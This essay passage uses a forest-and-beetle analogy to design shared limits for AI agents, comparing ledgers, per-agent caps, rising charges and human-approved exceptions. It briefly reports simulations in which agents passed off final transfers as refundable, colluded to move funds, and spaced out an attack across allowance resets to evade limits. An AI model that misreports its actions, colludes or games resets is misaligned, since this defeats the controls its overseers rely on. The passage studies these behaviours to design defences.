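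The keeper has to take the weights from its own map, because an owner who wanted to clear the central patch would have a reason to describe it as an ordinary one. When some simulated agents similarly passed off final transfers as refundable, losses exceeded the limit in 77 per cent of runs.

**Clearing that the ledger misses.** NOAA Fisheries detected only 5.45 of the estimated 14.8 right whale deaths and serious injuries a year, or about 37 per cent. If the ledger recorded clearings that poorly, 60 recorded clearings would mean about 162 real ones, more than the whole forest. The National Marine Fisheries Service's *Final 2024 Marine Mammal Stock Assessment Reports* (2026) likewise states that recorded deaths in a Bering Sea porpoise population are very likely too low, because they come only from stranded animals and people's own reports.

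The keeper of the ledger should therefore count the patches still standing instead of adding up the clearings that owners report. Satellite images make this much easier for forests than for whales. But accurate counting protects the beetle only if the registered owners clear less to offset what everyone else clears. If outsiders clear 20 patches, the ten owners can clear 20 fewer between them, and they may decide that taking part in the ledger isn't worth it.

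A shared allowance can make owners rush to clear before others use it up. If the keeper instead gave each of the ten owners six clearings, nobody would gain by clearing early, but some owners would need eight and others none. Letting owners sell unused clearings would solve this, as long as the keeper considers the patch's weight before approving each sale. A limit on each agent's share also makes it harder for one agent to take everything. In the purchasing simulation, colluding agents could move $200,000 when each agent was limited to 5 per cent of the budget, down from $459,000 without that limit.

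Trees that people expect to plant shouldn't add to the allowance. The Dutch nitrogen programme failed because it gave this kind of credit for expected improvements. An allowance that resets on a fixed schedule is nearly as risky. When the simulated account reset at the start of each of three periods, an attacker could complete 72 per cent of a long campaign by spacing it out. The forest's yearly allowance is safe only because the table ties it to the number of patches currently standing.

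Ecologists can estimate how much forest the beetle needs, but they can't set the limit alone, because they can't determine how much risk of extinction is acceptable or who should give up land to reduce it. In British Columbia, the nations whose rights were at stake negotiated the limit with the government after a court forced the government to act. For right whales, Congress set the goal and later paused some of the rules that might have achieved it. If the owners can suspend the limit whenever it starts to cost them money, its keeper has little more power than an adviser.

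### A charge that rises as the forest shrinks

Designers who dislike flat refusals could make each clearing more expensive than the last. Suppose that clearing one patch costs

0.5 ÷ (H − 30)

where H is the number standing just before the clearing. With 100 patches, the charge is about 0.007. It reaches 0.05 at 40 patches and 0.5 at 31, where one more clearing would destroy the beetle. If there are plenty of equally valuable tasks and agents clear only when they gain by it, the forest shrinks to the following sizes.

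| Reward per clearing | Flat charge of 0.01 | Rising charge | Cap at 40 patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | beetle lost | 40 patches | 40 patches |
| 0.10 | beetle lost | 35 patches | 40 patches |
| 0.25 | beetle lost | 32 patches | 40 patches |
| 0.60 | beetle lost | beetle lost | 40 patches |

The rising charge does much better than the flat one. Unlike the cap, it also lets valuable work continue in the last few patches above the threshold while discouraging trivial work there. If the designer is sure the threshold is 30, that flexibility may be worth having. If the threshold is really 35, the charge allows tasks worth 0.10 to wipe out the beetle, while the cap still protects it.

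Even with a rising charge, the agents still need a shared ledger. Suppose 60 patches remain and each of ten agents calculates its charge from that number. The charge for clearing four patches is about 0.07 and the task is worth 0.20, so all ten agents clear four and 20 patches remain. If the agents instead reserve patches one after another, each using an up-to-date count, the first five go ahead, but the sixth would face a charge greater than the task's value. The charge then has the same effect as the cap, but only for tasks worth 0.20.

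The two could work together, with a rising charge while more than 40 patches stand and a refusal after that. The charge would slow the rush and favour the most useful clearings, and the refusal would protect the beetle if rewards turned out higher than the designer expected. Some clearings below 40 might still be justified, such as a firebreak that saves the rest of the forest. In such cases, Mohammadi and Bindschaedler have a person approve a separate, recorded exception without raising the ordinary limit. The keeper could do the same for the firebreak, but would have to limit the total number of exceptions, since many small ones could also destroy the beetle.
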